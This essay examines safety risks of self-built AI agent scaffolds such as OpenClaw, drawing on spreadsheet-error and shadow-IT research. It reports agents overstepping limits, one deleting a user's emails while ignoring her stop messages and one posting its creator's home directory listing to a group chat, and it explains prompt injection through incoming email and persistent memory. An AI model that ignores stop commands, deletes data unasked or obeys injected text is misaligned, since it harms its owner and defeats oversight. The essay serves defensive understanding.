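# Safety risks of homebrew agent scaffolds built outside institutional controls

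## What a homebrew agent scaffold is and which controls it lacks

An AI agent uses a language model to act on a computer, for example by sending emails, editing files or running commands. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so a separate program prepares its input, carries out its actions and returns the results. That program is the scaffold (many papers call it a harness), and "agent" means the model and scaffold together, with their tools and stored files. A company that offers an agent to staff or customers will normally review the scaffold, test it, limit what it can reach and monitor it in use. Since 2023, and in far larger numbers since late 2025, individuals have been running agents without these controls. They write, assemble or configure a scaffold themselves, connect it to one of the most capable models on the market, and let it work on their own accounts and files.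 Such a scaffold is homebrew, whatever the quality of its code, because no organisation responsible for its safety has reviewed the setup.

A homebrew scaffold usually runs the same model that companies use. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, remarks that people often treat the model, its reasoning behaviour and the finished product as one thing. This is misleading for safety because the provider, the company that serves the model over an API (the interface through which programs call it), tests the model in scaffolds it chooses. Some of the results may not carry over when somebody puts the model into their own script.

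### From chat model to agent

An agent differs from a chat model in its planning, memory and tool use, according to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the best-known agent that people run on their own machines. The scaffold plays a part in all three. To plan, the model writes out some reasoning, requests an action, receives an observation and reasons again, for as many rounds as the scaffold allows. To give the model memory, the scaffold puts earlier text back into its context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The model uses tools through tool calls. To send an email, for example, it outputs a structured request that names the tool, the address and the wording, and the scaffold sends the email.

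The running example from here on is an agent that sorts its owner's crowded inbox every morning. It should file newsletters, flag messages that need an answer, draft replies and put junk in the trash. The owner gives the scaffold access to the real account and four tools: search the mail, read a message, move a message and send a message. The owner also adds a rule that the agent should suggest deletions and wait for a yes. Such an agent is an ordinary thing to want. Rudolph (2026), writing on behalf of the foundation behind OpenClaw in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, presents a simple first workflow in which an agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when something matters. O'Reilly describes a more autonomous version, which checks email at six each morning, drafts a reply before its owner wakes up and can also send it.

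### The execution loop

Underneath, the email-sorting agent is a loop:

```
history = [task]
repeat:
    prompt  = system_message + saved_files + tool_list + history
    reply   = call_model(prompt)
    if reply has no tool call: stop
    result  = run(reply.tool_call)
    history = history + reply + result
```

Here `task` is "sort the new mail", and the first tool call will probably be a search for unread messages. Large products have the same core. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the sequence as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence, which is the loop above with added steps for receiving input, streaming output and saving state. Each line of the loop determines something about safety, even if the person who wrote it wasn't thinking about safety.

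The scaffold builds the prompt that the model works from. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls this assembly of context the most consequential engineering decision in an agentic system, because the model has no access to its history or its abilities unless the scaffold includes them. The system message is the block of instructions that the scaffold places before the conversation, usually for the whole run. If the owner of the email agent types the rule about deletions as a chat message instead, the rule is stored in `history`, and a scaffold that replaces old history with a summary when the context window fills up (compaction) may lose it. The rule would normally have been kept in the system message, but the code has no warning to tell the owner about this difference.

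`call_model` sends the contents of the inbox off the owner's computer, unless the model runs locally. Any check on the provider's servers can only examine what passes through this call. The call also determines which model answers, and that model can change from day to day. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer in OpenClaw that can select among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others by performance, cost or availability. An owner may see the agent behave well for two weeks on one model, then have a different model sorting the mail when the first is down.

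In these seven lines, the run ends only when the model stops requesting tools. The code sets no limit on steps, time or money. Sending "stop" has no effect because the code doesn't check for messages from the owner.

As written, `run` then executes whatever the model requests, with all the rights of the owner's account. One more line of code could make it wait for the owner's approval before sending or deleting anything. This would be more reliable than putting the same rule in the system message, because the model can fail to follow an instruction, but the code would wait regardless of the model's output. Some people run agents without such a check. ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026), a machine-written summary of one user's test in September, reports that the interface showed "Default (Full Access)", a mode in which commands run on the computer without approval. This second-hand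 evidence from a single machine is enough to show that the setting occurs, but not how common it is.

The last line adds the result to the history, so it becomes part of the next prompt. For the email agent, the result is often a message from a stranger, and it enters the same context window as the owner's instructions. If the message contains a sentence phrased as a command, the model may obey it, which is known as prompt injection. Jin and colleagues identify the part of OpenClaw that assembles the context as a key point where untrusted content can shape later actions.

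Because the agent runs in a `repeat` loop, even a low error rate can produce many mistakes. An agent that is wrong about one message in a thousand will get twenty wrong in an inbox of 20,000, quite possibly before anyone has looked.

Persistent state is the files, memories, settings and add-ons that an agent keeps from one session to the next (`saved_files` in the code). In OpenClaw, much of it is plain text that a person can edit. OpenClaw's own project history lists files for operating instructions, the agent's identity and information about the user, along with a folder of long-term memories. Persistent state is convenient for the owner, but as Jin and colleagues point out, it also allows errors and injected text to remain after the conversation in which they first appeared. If the email agent once notes that messages from a certain address are always safe, it may act on that note for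 months.

A skill is an add-on package of instructions, and sometimes code, that gives an agent a new ability. Wang and colleagues divide a typical skill into a description that includes its trigger conditions, the instructions themselves, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. O'Reilly reports that OpenClaw users share thousands of skills on ClawHub and that agents can also write their own. Installing a skill lets its author add to the agent's prompt, and perhaps to what `run` executes.

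### Three kinds of homebrew scaffold

Some people write the script from scratch. The email agent needs little more than the loop above, the four tools and a password. Such a scaffold has only the protections its author thought to add, but it is short enough for the author to read in full.

Others install a self-hosted framework, a ready-made scaffold that runs on their own machine. Jin and colleagues divide one such framework, OpenClaw, into a gateway that connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, a runtime that builds prompts and handles tool calls, the tools, the skills, and the stored sessions. The user writes almost no code but makes many choices, including which accounts to connect, which skills to install, and who may send the agent messages. Many programmers have looked at the framework's code, but only the user has looked at this combination of choices. The code is also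 too large for one person to check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), was wary of running OpenClaw itself and liked a smaller rival, NanoClaw, partly because its core of about 4,000 lines is small enough for him to understand.

A homebrew scaffold can also be a vendor's finished agent with its settings changed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve actions, but an option whose name begins with "dangerously" skips those requests. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* is for people who embed the same loop in their own programs, with control over tools, permissions and cost limits. This kind of scaffold starts from the best position because a professional team built the loop and chose the defaults. But the team's tests are most informative about the settings it expected people to use, and a user who turns off approvals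 and connects an email account is no longer using at least some of those settings.

In practice the kinds run together. Someone installs OpenClaw, writes a skill for it and has Claude Code repair the skill when it breaks.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

Homebrew agent scaffolds became widely known in the spring of 2023 with AutoGPT, an open-source program that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and called it in a loop. AutoGPT often got stuck repeating the same steps. The models of the time were too unreliable for long tasks, which also limited the harm such programs could do.

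OpenClaw began as a WhatsApp message relay and became an assistant with access to its owner's computer in under four weeks. Willison traced its names through the project's version history. On 24 November 2025 it was Warelay, a command-line tool. On 3 December it became CLAWDIS, a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents", and by 19 December the description read "Personal AI Assistant". It was Clawdbot in January 2026, Moltbot from 27 January, after Anthropic had asked for a change on trademark grounds, and OpenClaw from 30 January. As early as 3 December, by OpenClaw's own account, the agent listed the entire home directory of its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, and posted the result to a group chat.

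The project grew very fast. By 15 February, Willison noted, it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub. Steinberger joined OpenAI that month, and the project passed to a foundation. Rudolph credits version 2.0, released on 30 August, to 933 contributors and says it contained roughly half of all the code contributions the project had ever merged. The release also simplified installation, so newcomers can start from an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription and finish the setup by talking to the agent. That probably brings in people who would never have written the loop themselves and who understand its code less well.

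How many people use it in autumn 2026 is hard to establish. The software runs on private machines, no public count of active users seems to exist, and scans of the internet find only the installations that can be reached from outside. The proxies are rough ones:

- Stars: about 389,000 for OpenClaw in September, against 243,000 for its rival Hermes Agent, according to ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), again a machine-written summary. A star costs one click and nobody has to install anything.
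- Downloads: MindStudio, which sells agent software, gives a low of around 835,000 a week in May and a peak of 4.7 million soon afterwards. Updates presumably count as downloads, and Rudolph mentions 106 releases in 230 days, so one diligent user could account for dozens.

A great many people have probably tried OpenClaw, but probably far fewer leave it running on a real inbox. The figures don't support a more precise estimate, though they do show clear demand for this kind of agent. Meta's Muse, an agent whose design OpenClaw inspired, launched on 8 September and had over 500,000 users in its first week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026). Muse is not homebrew, because it runs on Meta's servers under Meta's responsibility, but it may attract some people who would otherwise have set up an agent at home.

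### The missing controls

Institutional controls are the reviews, tests, access rules, logs and incident procedures that an organisation applies to software it is responsible for. Suppose a company wants the email-sorting agent for its staff. Before anyone builds it, a colleague who did not design it checks the plan for flaws. The team tests it on copies of mailboxes before release. The agent has its own account, with only the rights it needs. It logs its actions, and someone is assigned to read the log. A second person has to approve risky changes. A written procedure sets out who shuts the agent off when it misbehaves, who is told and how the mail is restored. Many companies fall short of this recognisable standard, but OpenAI describes something similar for the persistent agents it runs itself: control services outside the agent, a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what the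 agent can touch), automatic review, a separate identity for the agent, and records of what it does.

The homebrew owner starts with none of these, and can rebuild some of them alone.

Limited rights are the easiest control to add. The owner can open a second mail account for the agent and forward only some messages to it or, if the mail service allows it, let the agent read and label mail but not send or delete it. Many hobbyists have taken the partial step of giving the agent its own computer. *Agents Unleashed*, an article on OpenClaw's first wave, reports that Mac Minis sold out as people looked for dedicated machines for their agents. A separate machine protects the files on the owner's old one, but it doesn't protect the inbox if the agent logs in with the owner's own password.

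An incident procedure for one person fits on a page and covers how to kill the program, how to withdraw its access to the mail account, and where the backups are. It is best written before the first run. Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user whose account Willison reproduces, watched from a phone as an agent deleted emails from her inbox. Her messages telling it to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer.

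The owner of a homebrew scaffold can log the agent's actions with one extra line of code that writes each tool call to a file, preferably one the agent cannot alter. But someone also has to read the log, and an owner who built the agent because they had no time to read their inbox is unlikely to have time for that.

Testing is harder to do well alone than it looks, because the person who designs an agent tends to test the cases that the design already allows for. Yue's instruction to suggest deletions and wait worked on a small trial inbox but failed on her real one, which was far larger. A professional tester might or might not have thought to test for size. Each new model or framework version is also a reason to rerun the tests, and few people will do that every other day.

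The same problem is even clearer in design review. An owner can write down the plan, leave it for a week and then review it with a checklist, which will catch some slips. The review is much less likely to catch a wrong belief about how the scaffold works, because the owner still holds that belief while reviewing.

A second person is the only control that an owner cannot supply alone. A knowledgeable friend could fill this role, if the owner has one and is willing to ask. A second model that checks the first one's tool calls is a partial substitute, and probably a useful one. However, the owner configures both models, and a checker that sees the same emails is vulnerable to the same injected instructions.

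## What spreadsheet research shows about errors people make in their own programs

An owner who reviews a scaffold alone will miss some of its faults. Nobody seems to have counted the errors in homebrew scaffolds, so it is hard to estimate how many. Spreadsheets are probably the closest comparison with a long research record. A spreadsheet is also a program, and the person who writes its formulas usually wants the answer for their own work, has little or no training in software development, and seldom tests the result systematically.

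Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, drew three conclusions from this research. Few cells contain errors, but a large spreadsheet very probably has at least one error that makes a final figure wrong. Errors are also very hard to find. And people are far more confident in the spreadsheets they build than they should be.

### How small error rates add up

In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone built spreadsheets for various set tasks, and on average 3.9% of their cells contained an error. The tasks had known solutions, so the experimenters could count every mistake. Professional programmers do about as well. Panko lists four large collections of code inspections, with average error rates between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines. In the human-error research he cites, even novices make at most about twice as many errors as people with more than six months' experience.

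An error rate of 4% may sound tolerable, but a final figure often depends on a long chain of cells and can go wrong if any one of them is wrong. Suppose each cell has a probability *e* of containing an error. It is then correct with probability 1 − *e*. If errors are independent of each other, all *n* cells in the chain are correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, and the probability of at least one error is whatever remains:

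P = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

For 100 dependent cells, an error rate of 1% gives a 63% chance that something is wrong, and a rate of 5% gives 99%.

The same arithmetic can give a rough estimate of how likely a scaffold is to contain an error. Suppose the owner of the email-sorting agent makes 30 choices that matter for safety, such as which account the agent logs in to, which tools it has, where the rule about deletions is stored, who can send it messages, and when a run must end. If the owner has a 2% chance of getting each choice wrong, the chance of at least one wrong choice is about 45%. The table shows how much this result depends on the number of choices and the error rate.

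| Chance of error per item | 10 items | 30 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

The 45% is an illustration based on two assumptions, the 30 and the 2%, and nobody has measured the real figure. The 2% is borrowed from the range for cells and lines of code. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful even for spreadsheets. Bradley and McDaid (2009), in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, count each unique formula once because a copied formula inherits the mistake in the original. In the audit of 50 working spreadsheets that they discuss, one mistake affected about ten cells on average.

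Errors in a scaffold probably cluster too. For example, an owner who believes that the agent will always remember chat messages may put every safety rule in the chat. For a given error rate per choice, clustering makes an error-free scaffold more likely than the formula suggests, but it also means that a scaffold with one error is likely to have several.

### Finding the errors afterwards

In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people inspecting spreadsheets found about 60% of the errors. Panko describes one of these experiments, by Anderson, in which experienced spreadsheet users looked for 14 errors of varying difficulty. Fewer than 60% of the participants caught even the simplest errors, half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, and no participant found all 14.

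If a 60% detection rate applied to the 30 choices above, a review would cut the error rate per choice from 2% to 0.8%, and the chance of at least one remaining error from 45% to about 21%. That is well worth an evening's work, but the estimate is probably optimistic for an owner working alone, because the inspectors in most of these experiments were checking somebody else's spreadsheet and did not share the builder's misconceptions.

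In most of the experiments, researchers planted the errors, which may have made them easier to find than real ones. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, therefore used 44 spreadsheets that students had built for an earlier study, containing 97 errors the students had made by accident. New participants, each inspecting one spreadsheet, found 56% of them. They found 69% of the execution errors, where the builder had the right formula in mind but entered it wrongly, and 48% of the planning errors, where the builder had the wrong idea. Planning errors made up 84% of the total. A cell with a planning error may look correct because it contains what its builder intended.

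Omissions are even harder to detect. A missing factor has no cell to check, so an inspector going through a spreadsheet cell by cell will notice it only with a separate idea of what the spreadsheet should contain. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the overall model, which include omissions. The last figure is probably too low as a general rule, but *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010) also found that the auditing programs it tested performed reasonably on other types of error and much worse on omissions.

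Omissions are also common. In one task that Panko describes, participants had to price a wall built by crews of two working three eight-hour days. Omissions made up 53% of their errors, and almost all of these left out the number of workers, days or hours, even though all the information was on the page in front of them. Panko blames the wording of the task, which overloaded people's memory, so the share would be lower elsewhere. In another experiment it was 31%.

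The short execution loop described earlier has several faults of this type. It has no limit on steps, no check for a message from the owner and no pause before a deletion. The program runs and every line does what it should, so someone checking it line by line could reasonably conclude that it has no mistakes.

A written list of what a safe scaffold needs would supply the missing standard of comparison, but the evidence from spreadsheets is only moderately encouraging. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) describe an experiment by Kruck in which students without aids made 6.4 errors on average, while students given written advice on planning, formulas or testing averaged between 4.2 and 4.6. In a study by Purser and Chadwick, giving people a classification of error types led them to find more instances of risky practice but fewer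 wrong numbers. A checklist seems to direct attention to some problems and away from others.

Having more people inspect a spreadsheet catches more errors. In an experiment that Panko ran, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. If the three members had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 95%. The gap suggests that people tend to overlook the same things, which is a reason to choose a reviewer whose background differs from the owner's.

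### Why builders stay confident

Low detection rates would matter less if people knew about them and tested accordingly. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 80 management information systems students to build a two-year income statement. Thirty-five worked alone and 45 in groups of three, with one computer per group. Afterwards, the students estimated the probability that their own spreadsheet contained an error.

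The students who worked alone estimated their chance of having made an error at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. Those in groups of three estimated 13%, and the actual rate was 27%. The group rate is rough because it represents only four of 15 spreadsheets. Still, groups did much better than individuals while being only slightly more confident, so confidence had little to do with accuracy. Panko (2000) adds in *Spreadsheet Errors* that when the students were later told the results and asked whether they were among the 14% whose spreadsheets were correct, well over half raised their hands.

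People may underestimate the chance of an error in a whole spreadsheet partly because they don't calculate how the risk in each cell accumulates. In a second experiment, Panko asked students for the chance of an error in a single cell. Their average answer was 12.5%, which is much too pessimistic and implies a 99.6% chance of at least one mistake in a 42-cell task. Yet before starting that task, the students put the chance of a mistake in the whole spreadsheet at 40%, or at 60% if they had read a warning.

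The second experiment tested the effect of a warning. Before they began, half of the 55 students learned what percentage of earlier participants had got each of the two tasks wrong. Of these students, 25% produced two correct spreadsheets, compared with 7% of the others. Knowing the base rate therefore seems to make people somewhat more careful, although three quarters of those warned still got at least one spreadsheet wrong. The students also became more confident as they worked. Their average estimate of the chance of error fell from 49% before building to 38% afterwards. Panko's explanation is that people take catching some of their mistakes as a sign of skill, but don't notice the ones they miss.

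People need feedback to learn how accurate their work is, and untested work provides very little. Panko draws on research comparing expert bridge players, who see how each hand turns out and analyse it, with blackjack dealers, who deal thousands of hands without needing to think about the results. The bridge players judge their own accuracy well, while the dealers do no better than lay people. A spreadsheet builder who never tests is in the dealers' position. Aurigemma and Panko note that a programming error often causes a visible failure such as a crash, but a spreadsheet error usually just produces a wrong number, which may look as plausible as the right one. Skipping tests also saves time immediately, and the builder may never be penalised for it.

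Only some errors in a scaffold are readily visible to its owner. If the owner misspells a tool's name, the agent fails at once and the owner fixes the mistake. If the owner gives a mail-sorting agent more access than it needs, the agent still sorts the mail every morning. After a month, the owner has fixed a dozen visible faults, has seen the agent work on thirty mornings, and feels justified in having some confidence in it. But this experience doesn't show whether the excess access is safe, because that access hasn't yet made a difference to anything that happened.

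### How far the numbers can be trusted

Panko reports that intensive inspections found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in actual use. Commercial auditing firms did most of these inspections, which typically took several days. Powell and colleagues argue that figures like this one don't support a reliable estimate of how common errors are. The underlying studies defined errors differently or not at all, often did not explain how inspectors looked for them, and rarely described the spreadsheets or how they were chosen.

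Panko's earlier average, errors in 5.2% of cells, drew on 43 spreadsheets, 30 of which were financial models that Lawrence and Lee had reported on. But Lawrence and Lee had counted the "issues" that auditors raised with the developers on first drafts, and the developers revised the models six times on average before they were complete. An issue is not necessarily an error. When Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every suspicious item with its developer, only 117 of 381 issues turned out to be errors.

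This seems to me a decisive objection to the 5.2% but a weaker one to the 94%. Panko's 85 spreadsheets include the same 30 models, all counted as having errors, but about 91% of the other 55 had errors too. However, companies presumably pay for days of inspection mainly when a spreadsheet is large, important or already under suspicion, so the 94% is weak evidence about ordinary ones. The results also depend heavily on how errors are defined. One accounting firm reported "major" errors in 91% of the spreadsheets it examined, while experienced auditors told Panko in interviews that about 5% had serious errors.

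The audits by Powell and his colleagues give a milder picture. The auditors found no errors in nine of the 25 spreadsheets, and 47 of the 117 errors they did find had no effect on any result. The largest error changed a figure by more than $100 million. *Spreadsheet Prevalence* reports that 94% of the 50 spreadsheets in their earlier audit contained errors, which apparently matches Panko's percentage independently. Bradley and McDaid put the error rate in that audit at 1.79% of formula cells, or 0.87% counting only wrong results and not poor practice. Panko replies that the auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, and that inspections lasting about a week found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells. Both sides may be right, since short audits miss errors and long audits are usually done on difficult spreadsheets.

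So for finished work that people use every day, I would use an error rate of around 1% or 2%, which fits the field evidence better than 4% or 5%. The compounding argument still holds at lower rates, since even at 0.87% per choice, 30 independent choices give a 23% chance of at least one error. The findings on detection and overconfidence also hold, because they come from experiments where the researchers knew the right answers. Critics usually object that the participants in those experiments were students and the tasks were small. Experience made little difference where researchers compared students with experienced people, but the small tasks remain a real limitation.

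Powell and colleagues also found no detectable errors in any of the five spreadsheets from one small consulting company, which fits badly with Panko's view that errors are close to inevitable. The auditors credited the company's educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence. Elsewhere, high stakes did not reliably lead to care. A spreadsheet for staffing a medical practice was nearly perfect, while a financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating tax liabilities in the billions were confusing and error-prone. The developers most often blamed time pressure, and some said their spreadsheet had grown without anyone designing it. A homebrew scaffold can easily grow the same way, one convenient addition at a time, and its owner has no company culture to discourage this.

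### Where the comparison with agents fails

A spreadsheet produces the same output every time it gets the same inputs, so a formula that an inspector has verified stays correct until somebody changes it. The model in an agent can respond differently to the same inbox on two mornings, so one successful test doesn't show that the agent will always succeed. An agent that breaks a rule on 5% of mornings has a 36% chance of getting through 20 trial mornings without breaking it. Agents can therefore fail even when the scaffold has no errors, and the spreadsheet figures don't measure how often this happens.

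The variability can also help. A spreadsheet cannot detect that a formula makes no sense, but a capable model may flag an ambiguous instruction or hold off on a deletion that the settings would have allowed. Owners now often have a coding agent write the script, which probably reduces typing slips and faulty code, the errors that human inspectors find most easily. It may do less to prevent omissions, because the agent works from the owner's description, which may leave out the same things.

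A person also reads a spreadsheet's result before acting on it, and so has a chance to notice that it looks odd. Some developers in the 25-spreadsheet audit knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but accepted it because they saw that it gave the right answer. Others looked at a result and judged it close enough. An agent can send an email or empty a folder before anyone can make such a judgement, unless the scaffold makes it wait for approval. The harm from an error then depends on whether the action can be undone, whereas a spreadsheet cell recalculates as soon as its formula is fixed.

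The most serious difference is that the email agent, unlike a spreadsheet, reads text that may be hostile. Many of the harmless errors that Powell and colleagues found were references to the wrong cell, which happened to hold the same value as the right one. Such an error can stay harmless for years because nobody is trying to make the two values differ. But any stranger can email the agent and try different wordings until one works, so a wrong setting that would almost never matter by accident may matter as soon as one sender looks for it. The formula gives the probability that a weakness exists. For a spreadsheet, one can discount that probability by how rarely the weakness would affect a result, but when an attacker is involved, the discount may be very small.

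## Why people build outside the IT department, and what happens to security

If the inbox belongs to an employer, a wrong setting in the email agent also puts the employer's data at risk. This is one form of a problem organisations have long called shadow IT. *Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) defines the term as hardware, software or services that people build, introduce or use for their job without the organisation's explicit approval or even its knowledge. An employee who connects OpenClaw to a work account without approval is running shadow IT. Someone who runs it on a private account at home isn't, because there is no IT department to bypass. Research on shadow IT is still useful in both cases because it shows why people choose unreviewed tools and how well they protect them afterwards.

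### Why employees go around approved systems

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analyses interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company. Interviewers asked about the company's security policies, and employees explained, without being pressed, how they got around them. Fifty-three said that a security mechanism had blocked their main task, 47 that following the policy slowed their work, and 38 that slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solutions. One new team member used colleagues' logins for about four months and got their own access only shortly before leaving.

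All 118 employees knew that they handled information worth protecting, and 108 described steps they took to protect it. Kirlappos and colleagues call such homemade measures "shadow security" and worry mainly that these measures create false confidence. One employee copied files onto an unencrypted memory stick because this was quicker than following the policy, then deleted them from the stick. Deleted files can often be recovered, so this protected the data less than the employee probably thought.

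The interviewees were volunteers from a single company, so the counts don't measure how common each problem is elsewhere. But the main reason for non-compliance, conflict with productive work, seems to hold more widely. *Comply or die is dead*, which combines 126 interviews with a survey of 1,256 employees, also identifies it as the key driver.

People mostly gain speed by working outside the IT department. Haag and Eckhardt give the example of uploading a file to Dropbox instead of applying for an official remote connection. They add that shadow IT need not be a way around an obstacle, since some people use WhatsApp at work because their colleagues expect it. *Shadow IT* (2023), guidance from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists similar causes, including missing functions, slow request processes and not realising that a tool might introduce risk.

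A person building an agent alone at home has much the same motive but fewer restraints, because no coworkers are there to notice insecure behavior. Twenty of the people Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed said that their coworkers' reminders and reactions made them behave more securely. One had a teammate who turned people's screens upside down if they left their computers unlocked.

### Whether to forbid it

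The best argument for tolerating shadow IT is that a ban can hide it from the security team. A ban doesn't remove the need that led people to a tool, so they may keep using it and stop mentioning it. The team then can't fix a dangerous setup or learn which official system is failing. The NCSC advises against blame because punishing one person makes others reluctant to report what they do.

Haag and Eckhardt describe a vicious circle in which blocking a tool creates a larger obstacle and pushes its use into secrecy. Goyal's (2026) opinion column *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* applies the same argument to AI. The argument is plausible, but Haag and Eckhardt offered it as an expectation and asked other researchers to test it.

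The best argument for forbidding shadow IT is that employees take risks with data that belongs to other people. A customer whose records end up in a private cloud account never agreed to this, and the employee who put them there saves an hour but bears little of the possible loss. Employees also can't be relied on to judge the risk, as the memory stick example shows. A ban doesn't have to stop everyone to be worthwhile. Kirlappos and colleagues oppose simply stamping out shadow security, but they accept that hard technical restrictions may prevent it from developing, though they cause resentment. Interviews with people who evade a rule can't show how much worse things would be without it.

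Nobody seems to have measured how much use a ban stops and how much it hides, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Some of the disagreement goes away if one asks whether a system is secret as well as who runs it. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 publications, separates covert shadow IT from "business-managed IT", which a department runs openly and in agreement with the IT organisation. IT staff can divide responsibilities for a system they know about. A sensible policy would probably combine quick approval with a firm ban on a few things, such as letting an unreviewed program change customer records.

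### Shadow AI in 2026

The NCSC took a similar position on 7 September 2026 in a post on shadow AI, meaning AI technology outside an organisation's approved systems and processes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the agency expects the practice to persist because staff adopt services faster than employers can assess them. It recommends reducing shadow AI rather than trying to eliminate it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'* adds that a ban alone is unlikely to work because staff often turn to these tools when the approved ones don't meet their needs or the policies are unclear or too strict. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, the agency advises individuals to think about which service they are using before they share data, but it does not tell them to stop using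 AI.

The NCSC also warns in the post that an attacker who exploits a vulnerability in an agent could gain the agent's privileges and its access to data and services. The NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use agents with looser guardrails to exploit weaknesses elsewhere in an organisation's systems. In older shadow IT, an unapproved Dropbox folder exposes the files in it, whereas an unapproved agent exposes everything its login can reach, and an attacker may be able to make it act with that access. This strengthens the case for forbidding unapproved agents on work accounts.

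Separate guidance that the NCSC wrote with international partners sets a stricter standard for agents that organisations adopt deliberately. According to the agency's summary in New Business, organisations should start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. Greenberg reports that, under the guidance, an organisation shouldn't deploy an agent whose actions it cannot understand, monitor or contain. The email agent in its simplest form keeps no log and doesn't check for a stop message, so an organisation could not monitor it and arguably could not contain it.

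The share of employees who use unapproved AI is less certain than headlines suggest. The NCSC cites 71% of UK employees, a figure from Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. Censuswide surveyed 2,003 employees in October 2025 for Microsoft, which sells the approved workplace AI that it recommends as the remedy. The 71% includes anyone who had ever used an unapproved consumer AI tool at work; 51% said they did so every week. Infosecurity Magazine has also carried a headline figure of one in four, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how the question is asked.

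DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* cites a more independent survey by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, in which 28% of general practitioners used AI tools in their clinical work and 11% used public ones. The result is second-hand, and DNV is a risk-management company with its own interest in the subject. Some of the public tools may also have been approved.

None of these surveys counts agents, and there seems to be no independent count of those that staff run without approval. Official bodies have noticed the practice, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Spotlight* (2026) lists "rogue workflow automation" beside shadow AI. Microsoft's survey offers a hint about motives. Asked why they used consumer tools, 41% said they were used to them from private life, and only 28% said their company provided no approved option. If that is right, offering an approved agent won't be enough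 to make people give up the one they have at home.

### Programming for a result

People building at home have no policy to evade, and security depends on how they program for themselves. In their 2011 research survey, *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, Ko and colleagues define end-user programming as writing a program mainly to use its result. By this definition, a professional developer who automates their own inbox is an end-user programmer too. Professionals at work usually have explicit requirements and plan their tests, while people programming for themselves tend to work out the requirements as they go and rarely test systematically.

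Security suffers particularly badly from this habit, because many of its requirements describe things that should never happen, such as a stranger making the agent send a message. Programming skill doesn't help an owner who never thinks to write such a requirement down. People can now also produce code without that skill. *Cyber* (2026), from the accountancy body ICAEW, discusses "vibe coding", in which people, including novices, generate code by describing what they want in ordinary language.

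### Labelling a recipe

IFTTT ("if this, then that") is an online service for building simple automations, formerly called recipes and now called applets. A recipe joins one trigger to one action, for example "if it gets too hot, open the window". *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) examined the 19,323 unique recipes that users had shared publicly by May 2016.

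They gave every trigger and action a secrecy label and an integrity label. The secrecy label describes who can know that an event happened or see its details, and ranges from public, through groups such as Facebook friends or people in the same house, to private. The integrity label describes who can cause the event, and ranges from trusted (only the user) to untrusted (anyone), with several levels in between for sources such as a reputable newspaper or the voters on a Reddit forum.

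If S orders the secrecy labels from public (lowest) to private (highest), and I orders the integrity labels from trusted (lowest) to untrusted (highest), a recipe is safe when both of these hold:

S(trigger) ≤ S(action)

I(trigger) ≤ I(action)

The rules forbid private information from reaching a wider audience, and less trusted people from controlling something reserved for more trusted ones. Some labels, such as Facebook friends and housemates, are different groups with no order between them, so a flow from one to the other counts as a violation. An event can have several possible labels, so the researchers called a violation definite if every combination of labels broke a rule, and "maybe" if only some did.

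One of their example recipes saves the attachment of every new email to the user's OneDrive folder. Under their definitions, an incoming email is private, because only the user sees it, and untrusted, because anyone can send one. The folder may be private or shared with a group, so the recipe is a "maybe" secrecy violation. It is also a definite integrity violation, because it lets any stranger add files to a folder that only the user, or at most the group, should be able to add to. A malicious attachment could be copied to every device that syncs with the folder, where it would no longer look like it came from a suspicious email.

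By this method, 49.9% of the recipes had at least one possible violation, and 37.0% had a definite one. Popular recipes were as likely to have violations as obscure ones.

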